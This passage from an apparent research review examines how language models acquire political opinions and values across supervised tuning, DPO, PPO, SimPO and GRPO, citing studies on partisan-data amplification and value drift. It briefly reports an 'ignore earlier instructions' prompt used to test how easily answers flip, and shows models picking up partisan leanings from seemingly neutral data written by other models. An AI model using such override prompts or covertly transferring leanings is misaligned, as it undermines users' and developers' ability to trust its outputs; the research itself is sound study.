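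Moore and colleagues treat consistency as necessary for having a value, but not sufficient. A model could also pass a consistency test by assigning about 50% to every option, declining every question or agreeing with everything. DictaLM, a model that Osman and colleagues tested, came close to agreeing with everything. In the five countries with published results, it did not consistently oppose either the governing side or the opposition. Its support for a particular politician's post is therefore poor evidence that it values what the post proposes.

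To distinguish a model's values from its answering habits, researchers need questions for which the two predict different answers. If a model agrees too readily, they could ask it whether voting should be compulsory and also whether it should be voluntary. A model that supports compulsory voting should answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

A stable questionnaire result may also fail to predict what a model recommends when values conflict. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, gave ten tuned models a standard 40-item questionnaire about human values, then 1,440 scenarios in which two values conflict. One scenario, a government plan for mass surveillance to prevent terrorism, sets security against personal freedom. All ten models gave tradition and care for people close to oneself higher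 relative priority in the scenarios than in the questionnaire. Nine gave lower priority to conformity, and eight gave lower priority to concern for all people and nature.

Part of that shift may come from comparing ratings of short statements with GPT-4o's scores for longer answers. Zhang and colleagues also had the models argue from an assigned side. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the value scored highest when the model argued for it, lower with no assigned side, and lowest when the model argued against it. This mostly shows that tuned models follow instructions, but it also means any role implied by a survey prompt can affect the result. The study included no base models, so it doesn't show whether tuning makes the effect stronger.

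### Opinions in the training data

Controlling the opinions in a tuned model's training data is the most direct way to find out where its opinions come from. Liu and colleagues did this with OpinionQA questions on which two groups had different majority answers, such as the 200 questions on which Democrats and Republicans differed. They reworded each training question 25 times and made 11 datasets, in which the share of answers from one group rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They trained three base models on each dataset, using supervised tuning alone or followed by DPO, GRPO or both.

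They measured the result by an agreement score. If a model gives the first group's majority answer to *n*<sub>1</sub> questions and the second group's to *n*<sub>2</sub>, the score is

$$\text{Agr}=\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

Suppose 70% of the training answers are Democratic, and the trained model gives the Democratic answer to 90 questions and the Republican answer to 10. Its agreement score is 0.90, so training has amplified the imbalance by 20 percentage points.

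On questions that the training data covered in different wording, all the training methods amplified the imbalance. The effect remained when Liu and colleagues used the full distributions, so reading out only the most probable answer doesn't explain it. That readout would make a model that had learned to say yes 70% of the time appear to say yes every time. Having the models reason before answering largely removed the amplification, though the agreement score still followed the mixture.

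The training also changed the models' answers to questions it hadn't covered. As one group's share of the training answers rose from 30% to 70%, the models moved towards that group on these questions, and then levelled off. This fits the persona selection model, since a few hundred partisan answers could make a partisan speaker more likely in general. But the support is weak, because the new questions came from the same survey and divided the same two groups.

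Supervised tuning alone and the sequences that ended in DPO both amplified the imbalance strongly, while the sequences that ended in GRPO amplified it least. Supervised instruction tuning can therefore give a model a strong political leaning without preference training or reinforcement learning, if the responses in its training data lean one way.

The methods differed more when the aim was to remove a leaning. Liu and colleagues started from 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. Further supervised tuning on a roughly balanced dataset brought every version back to about 0.5. DPO on balanced data left them close to where they had started, and strongly partisan versions needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach balance. With some training sequences that included GRPO, no mixture of answers restored balance in some of the versions.

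Two models can give the same survey result but differ in how easily an instruction changes their answers, which a single survey of the finished models would not show. Among models that were neutral after two stages, an instruction to ignore earlier instructions and choose the opposing group's answer changed 58% of the relevant answers if the model had also been neutral after the first stage. It changed 7% if the model had been Republican after the first stage and 5% if it had been Democratic.

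Models can also acquire opinions from training data that doesn't express any. Liu and colleagues had partisan models answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary datasets, including grade-school maths, and trained smaller models on the answers. In every combination tested, smaller models trained on one side's answers ended up closer to that side than those trained on the other side's answers. Searching a training set for political content might therefore not reveal where a leaning came from, particularly if another model wrote the responses.

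### Which stage changes the answers

The opinion datasets were artificial, since real post-training data doesn't consist of survey answers chosen to favour one party. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used ordinary datasets instead and tested models repeatedly during training. The researchers asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", sampled five free-text answers to each, and had GPT-4o classify each one as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral.

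One study tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on either WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, a dataset of machine-written tasks and responses. Tuning on WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, and most of the change came within the first 9% of training. Tuning on Alpaca left the neutral share almost unchanged and raised support for immigration by 15 points. The base model and the questions were the same, so the tuning data accounts for the difference.

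The size of the change from the base model is harder to interpret. GPT-4o had no category for text that fails to answer the question, so it may have classed much of the base model's irrelevant output as neutral. Some of the early change could come from the model learning to answer at all. This doesn't affect the comparison between WildChat and Alpaca, because both models had learned to answer.

Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference training with UltraFeedback, a widely used set of ranked responses. They compared three methods: DPO, PPO (the reinforcement learning method used for InstructGPT) and SimPO (a simplified relative of DPO). They conclude that preference training usually changes values little, because the chosen and rejected responses in standard datasets express much the same values. For example, if both responses to a question about immigration are supportive and the chosen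 one is merely clearer, training on that pair is unlikely to change the model's stance much.

Their own figures suggest a more qualified conclusion. On abortion, immigration and climate change, all three methods reduced the share of neutral answers, by 5 to 24 points. SimPO raised support for action on climate change by 27 points, more than Alpaca had raised support for immigration. The method mattered as well as the data. On immigration, PPO raised support by 11 points and left opposition unchanged, while DPO raised support by 2 points and opposition by 10.

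Bhatia and colleagues built preference data in which the two responses did express different values. Training on this data could reshape the model's values, again in ways that depended on the method. Researchers studied a real pipeline by testing the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model after each training stage with almost 44,000 requests, each of which put two values in tension. Supervised instruction tuning and DPO caused the largest changes. Reinforcement learning, which for this model rewarded only answers that a program could check, changed little.

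Supervised tuning, whose data included safety examples, made Olmo 3 more cautious, and DPO reversed some of that. Comparing only the base and final models would have understated both effects. Many of the values in the test were closely tied to refusal, so a change in how often a model refuses can look like a change in a whole set of values.

Supervised tuning therefore often sets a model's first clear position on a subject, and preference training changes that position most when the preferred and rejected responses differ on the subject. Older comparisons such as OpinionQA can't separate the effects of the two stages because they tested only finished models.

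### What a survey answer shows about pretraining

Even if a tuned model says in 95 of 100 samples that voting should be compulsory, its base model may not have leaned that way, and its pretraining text may not have favoured compulsory voting. The WildChat and Alpaca models gave different answers about immigration after identical pretraining, so the answers of at least one were poor evidence of what that pretraining had produced. Neutral answers are no better as evidence, since the WildChat model probably learned its neutrality from GPT-3.5, another company's model.

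Pretraining may leave only a weak leaning on many such questions. When Liu and colleagues tuned three developers' base models on balanced opinions, most of the resulting models showed no clear preference for either group. However, supervised tuning also erased strong leanings that the researchers had trained in on purpose. Balanced tuning can therefore hide a model's earlier leanings, so the result doesn't establish how strong the base models' partisan leanings were.

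Agreement between the two models is somewhat better evidence. If a base model supports compulsory voting in several interview formats and its tuned version does too, the opinion may have survived from pretraining, or the developer's responses may have happened to favour the same side. To test this, a researcher could tune copies of the base model on datasets that lean in opposite directions on other political questions but leave out voting. If the opinion on voting stayed the same in both copies, it would be more likely to come from pretraining.

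A tuned model's estimates of other people's opinions are better evidence of what it learned in pretraining than the opinions it gives as its own. If it estimates that 55% of Americans would support compulsory voting, it probably learned most of what it needed for that estimate before post-training. Grief-Albert and colleagues tested three base models, and two of them estimated survey results more accurately than an even split would have. Those two models' errors, measured by total variation distance (TVD), were only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than their tuned versions'.
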